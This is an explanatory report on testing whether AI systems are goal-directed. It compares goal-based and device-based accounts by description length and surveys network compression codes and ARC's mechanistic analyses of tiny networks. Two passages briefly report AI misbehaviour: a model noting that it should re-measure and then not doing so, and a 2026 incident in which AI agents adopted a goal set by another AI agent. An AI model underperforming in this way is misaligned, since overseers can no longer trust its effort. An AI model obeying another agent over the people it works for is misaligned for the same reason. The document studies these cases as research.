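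A further probe predicted the model's next move correctly 66.5 percent of the time from activations just after the model's reasoning, against 25 percent for guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3 percent of cases from activations before the reasoning, against 0.1 percent for guessing. This is some evidence of a plan, but the researchers couldn't show that the model uses the information the probes decode. They copied in activations from a run in which the agent or goal was in a different position, and replacing those of a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing those of all layers at once did change it, but this is less informative because it comes close to giving the model a different grid.

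### Capability and effort

A model that fails to reach a goal may be unable to, or may not be using the abilities it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model with what it could have done:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of its capabilities − random return)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does badly, and a score of 0 means it does no better than chance.

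The researchers estimate a model's abilities from subtasks. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool whose typical error is 10 percent of a block's height. The researchers first ask for the height of a single block and record the model's errors. They then simulate 10,000 towers built by a model that makes errors of this size but always picks the two blocks with the greatest estimated heights. If the real towers are lower than the simulated ones, the model has not applied the skill it showed on the subtask.

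Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 fell short. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked to build two towers of equal height, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Encouragement in the prompt helped only a little. The two best models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored close to 1. *GDM paper*, a forum comment on the work, points out that the measure was therefore already nearly saturated. The measure also applies only to tasks whose result one can calculate from their subtasks.

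The measure has no device hypothesis either. A script that measures every block exactly once, whether measuring is the whole task or part of it, would score about 1 on the tower task, because its poor measurements lower both its result and the standard the result is compared with. A description-length test can take the idea of a limited planner from Everitt and colleagues. The agent hypothesis could include the errors that a model makes on subtasks, so that the same errors in a larger task would take fewer bits to encode.

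### The missing comparison

Nobody has scored GPT-OSS-20B's trajectories against a device, though they suit the purpose. The usual objection that the agent account gets its map free doesn't arise, because the grid is in the prompt and both accounts can read it. Only the planner would still need counting. A reasonable first list might look like this:

| Account | Prediction where the shortest route first leads away from G | Prediction for a useless key |
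|---|---|---|
| Device: always the same direction | That direction | No effect |
| Device: follow the wall | Along the wall | No effect |
| Device: step closer to G, sidestep if blocked | The wrong way | No effect |
| Device: approach the nearest letter, K or G | The wrong way | Picks it up whenever it is nearer |
| Agent: goal G, with a planner | The shortest route | No effect |
| Agent: goal G, sometimes K first, with a planner | The shortest route | Picks it up in some runs |

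The main alternative to the planner is the rule "step closer to G". This rule is a borderline device because it refers to a target but looks only one step ahead. It makes no mistakes in an open field but gets worse as walls are added. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy followed the same pattern, so the published averages can't show whether the model plans less accurately in mazes or follows a rule without planning.

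The comparison depends on the moves where the two accounts disagree. Suppose both assume a reliability of 87 percent, roughly the model's average. A correct prediction then takes 0.2 bits and a wrong one 4.5. If the model took the shortest route at 80 of 100 such squares and followed the simple rule at 15, the planner would save 281 bits. That is more than the roughly 116 bits that a written-out search added in the corridor example. A 2,000-bit planner would have to predict about 460 more moves correctly than the simple rule, a margin that 3,000 trajectories could easily supply. The observer should choose the programs on half of the grids and score them on the other half, to keep either account from fitting chance patterns.

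The model's moves towards the key are evidence against the hypothesis that its only goal is G. If the 100 trajectories without a door averaged 15 moves, about 42 moves were not optimal, and about 32 of those went towards the key. Encoding these 32 as errors takes some 214 bits more than if the hypothesis had predicted them. Adding the key as an occasional goal could recover most of this. However, specifying the trajectories in which the key was a goal takes 66 bits if it was one in 17 percent of them, which leaves a gain of at most about 150 bits. On the grids with two routes, predicting the preference for the key's side saves only 9 bits over 100 trajectories compared with an even split, although the preference looks striking.

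The letter rule doesn't fit well either. It would approach the key about as often with a door as without one, but the model's rate fell from 100 percent with a door to 17 percent without. A planner explains the drop, but so does the device "if there is a D in the grid, fetch K first", which is close to the prompt's instructions. The published grids can't distinguish these two explanations. A grid with a door that doesn't block the shortest route could, because only the device would fetch the key there.

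### Clumsy agents and strange goals

Goal-directedness should not depend on skill, but any score based on prediction tends to be lower for unskilled agents. *Goal-directedness*, a forum post on explanations that involve goals, gives the example of a wasp that drowns in a trap baited with sugar water. The hypothesis that the wasp wants to be in the trap predicts exactly what happens, while the hypothesis that it wants sugar predicts that a competent wasp would stay out. Similarly, a chess player who usually loses to a stronger one may look like someone trying to lose.

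MEG allows for incompetence through β but still has the same problem. Suppose a weak player loses every game against a grandmaster. Someone moving at random would too, so the algorithm finds no difference in utility and sets β to zero. The weak player gets a MEG of zero for the goal of winning, however sensible the individual moves are. Language models can also look aimless. When Arghal and colleagues hid parts of the grid until the agent came near, GPT-OSS-20B and the much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking both retraced their steps needlessly and walked towards dead ends they had already seen.

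The post responds by adding limits to the agent account and counting their complexity. The observer's own picture of the world adds no bits, but every departure from it does, whether it is a false belief, a poor sensor or a shallow search. On this account, the wasp wants sugar and wrongly believes that it can fly out again. If stating this belief takes 20 bits and each drowned wasp otherwise adds 4 bits as an error, including the belief gives a shorter description once more than five wasps have drowned. An experiment can test the strange goal, "it wants to be in the trap", which gets both cases wrong if wasps ignore an unbaited trap and crowd around an open dish of sugar water.

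Limits on the agent can also explain too much. According to a conjecture in the post, beliefs, goals, knowledge or reasoning could each fit any behaviour perfectly if made complicated enough. Counting the bits prevents this, as it does with contrived goals. A subtler danger is that a detailed description of how the agent reasons can make the goal redundant, so that it stays in the account but no longer affects the predictions. The observer can check for this by deleting the goal and seeing whether the total description gets shorter. If it does, the account was really describing a device.

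### Whether the result depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their cases target MEG. For example, if the grid contains no cheese, every policy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering is indistinguishable from looking for it. MEG is then zero for every policy, which they interpret as all policies being equally directed towards the cheese. Counting bits gives a clearer answer because stating the cheese goal takes bits but doesn't help predict the moves, so a description that includes the goal is longer than a plain list of moves.

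It can also be unclear whether the mouse wants cheese, this particular piece of cheese, or relief from hunger. If all three goals imply the same moves, a log of those moves doesn't distinguish them. A mixture code can encode the log without choosing one goal. But predicting what the mouse will do when the cheese runs out requires knowing which goal it has, and that requires observing it in new situations.

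Another of their objections can't be answered this way. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A planner for such cases would be longer and slower than any considered so far, which would count against the agent account.

One group of researchers argues that looking inside a system doesn't settle questions about its goals, since different mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only the weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This shows that raw weights are hard to interpret, but the networks could still contain traces of their goals. Arghal and colleagues located the goal square from activations, though that goal had been given in the prompt.

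Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, that whether a system is an agent depends on choices the system itself doesn't determine. On the definition they adopt, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, pursues a goal, and adapts what it does to what it observes. They argue that each of these four properties depends on such a choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can count as having the goal of doing so.

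Testing a language model requires deciding whether the prompt is inside the agent's boundary. GPT-OSS-20B has the goal of reaching G if the prompt is inside, but otherwise has at most a tendency to do what prompts ask. *Math for AI safety* mentions the old view that a program's goal belongs only to its human operator, and gives the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a counterexample, in which hundreds of AI agents took up a goal that another AI agent had given them.

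The result of a description-length test holds only for a stated boundary, device language, goal language and noise model, which the observer writes down before counting. Rajcic and Søgaard accept such measures as useful heuristics as long as the assumptions are explicit. Fixing these choices also lets the observer reject goal attributions that are merely possible. For the broken thermostat, "always output 20" is at least as short as the goal description, which has to name the same number and also needs a planner.

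Disclosing the frame isn't enough if the observer can choose it after seeing the result. The observer could make GPT-OSS-20B look more like an agent by adding the key to the list of goals, or less like one by adding a rule about doors to the devices. Fixing both lists in advance, and trying them first on programs whose workings are known, would remove much of this freedom. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest predictive power as one possible principle. This would help with most of the choices, because anyone can check which account better predicts the next thousand moves in new mazes. It wouldn't settle whether the device language may contain a planner, since a device with a built-in planner predicts every move as well as the agent account does.

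## How many bits a trained network takes to write down

The weight file of a trained network is a ready-made device description, since it reproduces every output without mentioning a goal. For a network with 100 million weights at 32 bits each, the file takes 3.2 billion bits, and almost any description that uses a goal looks short by comparison. A fair test has to compress the file as far as possible before comparing the two.

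### Rounding and removing weights

Quantisation stores each weight less precisely. In a simple version, a programmer chooses a limit on the size of the weights, moves any weight beyond it back to the limit, divides the range into equal steps and rounds every weight to the nearest step. With limits of ±0.9 and steps of 0.3, there are seven possible values, so each weight takes 3 bits instead of 32. A weight of 0.41 becomes 0.3, and a weight of 1.2 becomes 0.9.

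Pruning sets the least useful weights to zero. The code has to record which weights remain as well as their values. If 100,000 of a million weights remain, recording which ones takes about 470,000 bits, and recording their values at 8 bits each takes 800,000 bits. The total is about 1.27 million bits, compared with 32 million for the original file.

Both methods change the network's outputs, so the final length depends on how much change the observer accepts. *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best quantisation methods for language models reach 4 bits per weight or slightly less, with a minor loss in performance. But the compressed file still grows in proportion to the number of weights, however little the network has learned. Suppose someone fills a network with billions of random weights and trains it on a handful of examples. The random seed and the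 examples describe the result very briefly, but the weights look like noise, and neither rounding nor pruning would reveal how simple the network is.

Training can also be restricted from the start, so that the weights move only along a small number of directions, picked with a random seed, in the space of all weights. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) calculates how many bits this takes for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. In earlier experiments, 290 directions were enough for 90 percent accuracy, so 290 numbers of 32 bits each, or 9,280 bits in total, describe a network with many more than 290 weights.

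### Why some networks tolerate coarser rounding

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) explains compressibility through singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different parameter settings produce the same outputs. It defines a code that gives a hypothesis a shorter description when more of the parameter space expresses it. If one setting in a thousand gives nearly the right predictions, specifying those predictions takes about 10 bits.

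As the observer lowers the permitted error ε, this share shrinks roughly as ε to the power λ, so the description takes about λ · log₂(1/ε) bits. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient. For a model with two parameters and a permitted error of 1/256, λ is 1 and the description takes 8 bits if both parameters matter in the ordinary way. If one of them has no effect, λ is 1/2 and the description takes 4 bits. In the paper's third example, the set of good settings has a more complicated shape, λ is 1/4, and the description takes 2 bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove that for *n* data items there is a two-part code whose total length exceeds that of a code based on the true distribution by about λ · log *n*. In classical statistics the corresponding term is half the number of parameters times log *n*, which is usually far too high for neural networks.

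They then tested whether λ predicts compressibility in the Pythia family of language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They estimated λ for versions saved at different points in training, then reduced the number of rounding steps for each until its loss rose by 0.5. Models with a higher λ needed more rounding steps. The relationship was close to a straight line over large parts of training, with an R² of at least 0.98 (1 would be a perfect fit), although the fits leave out some of the saved versions. Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones gave a similar but looser pattern, and the pruning results were too irregular to compare.

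This evidence is weaker than it looks from the R². Both λ and the required number of steps mostly rise during a training run, so almost anything else that grows steadily over the run would also correlate with compressibility. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to the settings of the sampling procedure, as Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody knows the true values for large language models. The tolerance is also a problem for a test of agency. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, an increase of 0.5 means the typical probability of the correct next token falls by about 40 percent. The compressed model is then noticeably worse than the original and may well behave differently in the situations the observer wants to explain.

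### Noisy weights

In 1993 Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp proposed choosing the precision of each weight separately, a method now known as the variational code. Training produces a distribution of values for each weight, in practice a bell curve. The curve is wider for weights whose exact values matter less. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on a broad prior distribution.

Suppose the prior treats every value between −1 and 1 as equally likely, and the network works equally well with a certain weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.5. That interval is an eighth of the full range, so specifying it takes 3 bits. The sender transmits an exact 32-bit value, but uses 29 bits of some other message to choose it from within the interval. Once the receiver has decoded the data, it can repeat the training, find the interval and recover those 29 bits, so the weight has used only 3 bits. This is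 called the bits-back argument. A weight that has no effect on the outputs takes no bits, because its interval is the full range.

With α for the prior and β for the distribution that training produces, the total length is

KL(β‖α) + average log loss of the data under β

where KL is the relative entropy. The first term measures the weights and the second the data. The code also works for small classifiers such as the probes that Arghal and colleagues trained on a language model's activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses it to measure how complex a probe is. A probe with three million weights may therefore add far fewer bits to an account than its weight file would.

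The variational code gives a short description only if the training algorithm finds one. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) used a version of the code as the objective for training transformers, the type of network used in language models, to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. Training from random weights produced a network that took 2.8 million bits to describe. It was right on all the training strings but on only 60 percent of the strings in a test of generalisation to other lengths. When training started instead from weights compiled from a hand-written program, the network took 870 bits and was right on every string in both sets. The second network scored better on the training objective, with a description about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random weights never found it.

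Shaw and colleagues also prove that, as transformers grow in size and depth, some codes give descriptions as short as the best possible program, up to a constant. In their construction, most of the weights act as a fixed interpreter, and the program is stored in extra tokens placed before the input. Such a code would be a poor choice for the device side of an agency test because it amounts to a general-purpose programming language, so a short device description could contain a planner.

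### The prequential code

The prequential code transmits the labels without transmitting any weights. The sender and receiver share the network's architecture, the training procedure, the random seed and the unlabelled inputs. The sender encodes the first label using the untrained network's predictions. Both sides then train their copies of the network on that label, the sender uses the updated network to encode the second, and so on. The following example has two possible labels and six items.

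| Item | Probability the network gives the correct label | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The six labels take 3.1 bits, compared with 6 for a plain list. The device formula in the gridworld tests can be read the same way, since it predicts each move from counts of earlier moves. In practice, retraining after every item would take too long, so researchers encode the data in blocks and retrain between blocks.

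Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The figures all measure the encoding of the labels for a receiver who already has the images. The two rows for weight files count only the weights, so the true totals are higher.

| Code | MNIST (thousands of bits) | CIFAR-10 (thousands of bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain list of labels | 199 | 166 |
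| Weights at 32 bits, then labels | over 8,600 | over 428,000 |
| Compressed weights, then labels | over 400 | over 14,000 |
| Variational | 22.2 | 89.0 |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 45.3 |

This surprised them, because variational training minimises its own code length directly, while the prequential code used ordinary training. They suggest that the optimisation may be imperfect, or that independent bell curves may be too crude to describe which weights work well together. The networks with the best variational codes were also small and less accurate. On CIFAR-10, the network with the best variational code reached 66.5 percent accuracy, compared with 93.3 percent for the one with the best prequential code.

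The prequential code works poorly when data are scarce, because a large network may make confident mistakes after its first few examples. On CIFAR-10, one network predicted better than guessing after about 1,000 images, but its total code length didn't drop below that of a plain list of the labels until 5,000.

An observer could use this code for the device side of an agency test by replacing the labels with actions. A fresh network would learn to imitate the system under test, and the sum of its log losses would be the length of the device account. Suppose the imitator's loss is half a bit per move higher than the goal account's over the first 10,000 moves, and the same afterwards. That adds 5,000 bits to the device account, more than enough to offset a 2,000-bit planner in the goal account. But the imitator might itself learn to plan, so the observer would be comparing a goal stated in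 advance with whatever a network can learn from examples.

### From the data to the network

A prequential code encodes labels, and Yang and colleagues stress that none of its bits belong to the weights. But the receiver ends up with the trained network, so the code must contain the information needed to reconstruct it. The usual estimate of that information is the length of the code minus the bits the final network would need to encode the same labels. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this difference as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. If the final network in the example gives every correct label a probability of 0.97, the six labels take 0.3 bits, and the estimate for the network is 2.8 bits.

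Yang and colleagues prove that, for networks that fit nearly all their training labels, this difference is on average an upper bound on the description length of the weights. The proof uses a code that gives the shortest codewords to the weights that training produces most often. Nobody could write out such a code for a large network, so the result doesn't provide a usable description. The difference is still informative, since its correlation with the gap between training and test performance was above 0.9 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

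For language models, the full prequential code is too long to be useful. It encodes every token of the training text, and most of that information is about which particular sentences the text contained. At 2 bits per token, 2 billion tokens take 4 billion bits, more than the weight file of a 100-million-weight network. Qiu and colleagues found that the prequential codes of networks of this size were longer than their weight files.

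Their alternative, requential coding, describes a trained network, the student, without encoding any particular text. It also uses a teacher network, which usually learns from real data. At each step, the student generates many candidate texts from a shared random seed. The sender uses the teacher's probabilities to select one and transmits its number in the list, and the student trains on that text. The receiver has the same student and seed, so it can generate the selected text and repeat the training step without having the teacher.

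The number of bits per step is roughly the relative entropy between teacher and student, so almost no information has to be sent where the two networks agree. Suppose the student considers two words equally likely and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Transmitting a word drawn from the teacher's distribution would normally take 0.97 bits, but selecting one from the student's proposals takes only about 0.03. Each message also has an overhead of a few bits, which is negligible for large batches.

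With this method, Qiu and colleagues describe language models in about 1 bit per weight when the amount of training data is well matched to their size. At a fixed level of performance, larger networks had shorter codes than smaller ones because they learn more from each example. A code based on rounding couldn't show this, since it needs at least 1 bit for every weight.

Requential coding describes the student, though, which only approximates its teacher. To apply it to an existing network, an observer would have to train a student to imitate that network and then check that the two behave alike in the tests of interest. The student could fail to reproduce a detail such as GPT-OSS-20B's tendency to fetch useless keys, with hardly any effect on the average loss. Measuring the code length takes about 2.3 times the computation of ordinary training. Producing the code would take far longer, because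 the number of candidates grows exponentially with the relative entropy. The code length also never decreases, even if the student later forgets what it learned.

### Structure that a limited observer can find

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use these codes to measure how much structure a dataset contains for an observer with limited computing time. Among all programs that run within a time limit *T*, they take the one that gives the shortest two-part description of the data *X*:

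*P*\* = the program *P* that minimises |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

The program's length, |*P*\*|, is the data's epiplexity. The second term is the data's time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. A very short program can produce the output of a good pseudorandom generator, but no fast method can predict that output, so it has almost no epiplexity and nearly maximal time-bounded entropy.

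Nobody can search all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate their lengths with prequential or requential codes. They warn that the prequential estimate isn't rigorous, because it is the difference between two upper bounds, which need not be an upper bound itself. The prequential estimate was typically several times larger than the requential one. Using networks of up to 160 million weights and at most 5 billion training tokens, they found the most structure in web text, less in chess games and the least in small images, where over 99 percent of the information was random.

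One of their experiments shows how a time limit can change which description is shortest. It used a row of cells that are either on or off, and a simple rule set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. One network had to predict the row many steps ahead in a single pass, while another could write out the intermediate states. With little computation, the first network gave the better description, and it extracted more structure as the computing budget grew, probably patterns that move and collide in regular ways. Beyond a certain budget, the second network suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule and applied it repeatedly, and the estimated structure fell sharply. Like the second network, a planner has a short description but needs a lot of computation each time it runs. A time limit on the accounts in an agency test can therefore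 determine whether a long list of reactions or a short search procedure is the better account.

### Describing a network by how it was trained

A network's training code, data and random seed also describe it completely, provided that every step of training can be repeated exactly. For AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, this description is short because it contains only the rules, the learning algorithm and a seed, with no human games. In one made-up example of such a program, the training code takes 50,000 bytes (400,000 bits), including 100 bytes for recognising checkmate, and the network it produces takes a billion bytes.

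Training on human data makes the recipe much longer. AlphaGo's policy network learned from 30 million positions. Listing the experts' moves in those positions takes up to 255 million bits, at 8.5 bits per move. For a language model, the recipe includes the training text.

One proposal treats a short recipe as a sign that a policy has a goal. It writes the policy as

π = RL(*p*(*D*))

where *D* is information about the environment, such as a map. The procedure *p* turns this information into a reward function, and RL is an ideal reinforcement learning algorithm that returns the best policy for that reward. For a maze, *p* might give a reward of 1 at the exit and a small penalty everywhere else. This takes the same number of bits however large the maze is, if the map isn't counted. A table with one move per square takes 800 bits for a grid of 20 by 20 and 3,200 bits for one of 40 by 40. Contrived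 rewards gain nothing here either, because *p* then has to contain about as much information as the table.

A reader objected that a policy which always takes action A also has an extremely short description, though few people would say it has a goal. The proposal's author agreed that it has none, mainly because the policy does nothing to ensure it can still take action A if something goes wrong. Another reader suggested that this policy is different because its goal concerns only its own output. The author found this distinction useful but didn't accept that a goal has to be part of the world. Comparing descriptions with and without a goal handles this case more simply, as it did with the robot that always goes left. "Always A" is already about as short as a description can be, so adding a goal can't shorten it.

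AlphaZero's training recipe is not an agent account, even though it includes the goal of winning. An agent account has to predict behaviour by working out which actions serve the stated goal, and the goal in a recipe is the one the trainers rewarded, which may not be the one the network pursues. For example, the recipe for the CoinRun network rewards reaching the coin, but the trained network runs to the right and ignores the coin. The goal "reach the coin" therefore gives wrong predictions whenever the coin has moved. The recipe still predicts the network's behaviour correctly, but only because it recreates the weights exactly.

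A recipe isn't a satisfactory device account either. It leads from inputs to outputs without assuming that the network wants anything, but it explains how the network was made, not how the network selects an action. Training may have produced a planner, a list of reflexes or a mixture of both, and the recipe doesn't show which.

The bit count depends on whether the device language allows recipes. A recipe reproduces every move, while an account with a goal has to encode the network's mistakes. If those take 2 bits per move on average, the 400,000-bit recipe becomes the shorter description after at most 200,000 moves, even if the network is an excellent planner. Adding the logarithm of the training time to the recipe's length hardly helps, since it came to only 60 bits for a CoinRun network. A strict time limit would work better. If an account may use only as much computation as running the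 network takes, it can't replay the training, and the observer has to encode the weights in some other way. The best choice is probably to keep recipes out of the device language and report their length separately.

### An upper bound without a mechanism

Any code that reconstructs a network gives an upper bound on the length of that network's device description. A compressed weight file reconstructs the rounded network, a requential code reconstructs the student, and a recipe reconstructs the original. A learning coefficient can suggest how far compression might go, as can the prequential length minus the final network's log loss on the same labels. However, neither is a description that could be decoded into a network.

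An upper bound on the length of the device description can count against the agent account but can't establish it. If a game-playing network has 100 million weights and is coded at 1 bit per weight, its device description takes 100 million bits. If the goal, the planner and the network's mistakes over a fixed set of positions take 300 million bits, the device description is already shorter, and better compression would only widen the difference. If they take 20 million bits, the agent account is shorter than the device description found so far, but a much shorter device description may exist. On the parity task, for example, training from random weights gave 2.8 million bits, while a network of 870 bits does the task better.

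These codes also don't help anyone find the shorter description. Someone who decodes the 100 million bits has a working copy of the network but still doesn't know whether it looks ahead or reacts to local patterns. To find out, they would have to explain what the weights compute, which researchers have fully done only for very small networks.

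## Complete mechanical descriptions of very small networks

A mechanical description explains how a network computes its outputs, using fewer bits than a list of its weights. An observer who had one could use it on the device side of an agency test instead of a compressed weight file. *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, shows that this is still far off. It is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, meant as a challenge to anyone who hopes to understand larger ones. The largest network that ARC's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 weights.

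### Surprise accounting

To say that a description is complete, one needs a way to score it. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes this sum:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation is the number of bits in the facts it relies on, counting only facts that could have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the behaviour still is to someone who knows those facts. The sum of the two has the same form as a two-part code. A lookup table can have the lowest total if the network has memorised its answers.

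ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The top and bottom halves are each a tree of seven gates that takes all eight inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
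|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Eight inputs have 256 possible settings, and the output could be TRUE or FALSE for each, so without an explanation the behaviour has a surprise of 256 bits. It takes 1 bit to specify that the final gate is an OR and not an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now has a surprise of 0.415 bits instead of 1.

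Every connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the eight pairs at the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In the seven later pairs, both have one or neither does. Stating these 15 regularities takes 15 bits. They imply that the two halves tend to disagree. The correlation between them is −1 at the inputs and shrinks by half at each layer, to −1/8 at the final gate. This raises the probability of TRUE from 75 percent to about 78 percent, which saves 15.08 bits, so the total falls by only 0.08 bits.

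Finally, the bottom half has an OR gate wherever the top half has an AND gate, and vice versa. Pointing this out for seven pairs takes 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws ("not both" means the same as "at least one is not"), the bottom half therefore computes the negation of the top half, so for any input one of the two halves is true, and nothing remains to explain. This last step works only because of the pattern of NOT gates, but someone who judged each step by the bits it saved would have had almost no reason to look for that pattern, so a search for mechanical descriptions can easily stop too early.

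ARC considers an explanation complete when its total surprise is no larger than the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. About one in 8.4 million (2 to the power 23) random circuits of this shape has all the regularities in the table. The circuit's designer drew the top half at random and then copied and negated it, so there is probably no shorter explanation.

### Explaining a circuit or replacing it

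Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, distinguishes surprise accounting from the minimum description length principle, which selects a model for a set of data. Here the data would be the 256 inputs, each paired with TRUE, and the principle would select a circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. If the circuit had to consist of the same kinds of gates as the original, it could compute "*x*₁ or not *x*₁". Surprise accounting doesn't allow the original circuit to be replaced, because its purpose is to explain why that circuit behaves as it does.

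An agency test can use either kind of device account, and the two can differ greatly in length. "Always TRUE" takes about 1 bit and predicts the behaviour perfectly, while the explanation of the circuit takes 23 bits. A test that scores only behaviour should use the shorter account. But that account doesn't describe the inside of the circuit, so it can't show whether a network contains a planner.

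The figure of 23 bits also depends on what ARC calls the reference class, the other circuits one thinks there might have been. The tally assumes that AND and OR are equally likely at every gate, independently of the rest of the circuit. Suppose instead that engineers often build one half of a circuit by negating the other, so that one circuit in 16 has this pattern. Specifying the pattern then takes 4 bits instead of 22, and the total drops from 23 bits to 5. Choosing a reference class therefore raises the same difficulty as choosing a device language. Hilton says that ARC wants to allow several reference classes, perhaps including subjective ones that match no precise prior, and concedes that much of the accounting remains ambiguous or informal.

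### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and output the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, meaning they process one number at a time and carry their neurons' values over to the next step. At each step, each neuron multiplies the new number and every neuron's previous value by weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative sum with zero. After the last number, the network computes a score for each position and outputs the position with the highest score. A network with *d* neurons that reads *n* numbers has *d* + *d*² + *dn* weights.

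| Neurons | Numbers | Weights | Accuracy | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

With two numbers, *x*₀ and *x*₁, the second-largest is simply the smaller. Because the neurons only add, multiply by constants and cut off negative values, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores is *a*₀*x*₀ − *a*₁*x*₁ for some positive constants *a*₀ and *a*₁. The Alignment Research Center counts the surprise of its explanation as follows:

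- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size, which together determine how the wedges are arranged;
- 4 bits for which constant is larger in each of four wedges, which guarantees the right answer there;
- 22 bits for the two wedges that contain the line *x*₀ = *x*₁, where the constants have to be almost equal and in fact agree to about 1 part in 2,048, or 11 bits each.

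The total is about 40 bits, compared with 320 for the ten weights at 32 bits each. The explanation leaves almost no surprise, because the slight mismatch in the last two wedges accounts for the error rate of 1 in 13,000. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of selection during training.

The analysis also let the researchers build a perfect version by hand, in which every weight is 1 or −1. After the network reads the second number, one neuron contains *x*₁ − *x*₀ if that is positive, and the other contains *x*₀ − *x*₁ if that is positive. Computing the scores then only requires comparing the two. The trained network does a rougher version of the same calculation, and more than half of the 40 bits are used for the near-equality that the hand-built weights make exact.

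### Why checking every case stops working

Going through the wedges one by one is brute force, and ARC accepts it only because there are six of them. Each further number the network reads adds another layer of computation, which cuts the existing regions into smaller ones, so the number of regions grows exponentially. If each number after the second tripled the count, a network that reads ten numbers would have about 39,000 regions. At 1 bit per region, the explanation would be almost three times as long as the network's 432 weights, which take 13,824 bits. The real count is probably much higher, because this network has 16 neurons. An explanation longer than the weights can't be complete in ARC's sense, because training can't have selected for more bits than the weights contain.

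For the network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries so that one check could cover several regions. They estimated the network's accuracy from its weights in two ways, both about as efficient as running the network on random samples. They think this is a more or less full understanding of the network, though they are less sure than they are for the network with ten weights.

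In the network with 432 weights, they looked for neurons that compute something recognisable. Neuron 2 approximates the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and neuron 4 approximates how much the latest number raised that maximum. Neurons 7, 6 and 1 each approximate a maximum minus the latest number. Neuron 7 takes the maximum of all the numbers so far, neuron 6 leaves out the last but one, and neuron 1 leaves out the last but two. Maxima that leave out one number are useful because, if that number is the largest, the maximum of the rest is the second-largest. The hand-built version computes all ten of these maxima.

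The analysis covers only these five neurons. Most of the other 11 have denser connections, and most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in the hand-built version.

A short calculation shows what a full mechanical description of this network would be worth. Suppose an observer describes it simply as giving the position of the second-largest number. That is right for 95.3 percent of inputs, and encoding the errors takes about 0.42 bits per input if they are spread evenly over the nine wrong positions. The weights reproduce every answer, errors included, so they become the shorter description after about 33,000 inputs. A 2,000-bit description of the mechanism that also predicted the errors would overtake the simple one after fewer than 5,000. (The simple description could serve as a rule or as a goal, which makes this network as much of a borderline case as the thermostat.)

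### Proofs, estimates and an open challenge

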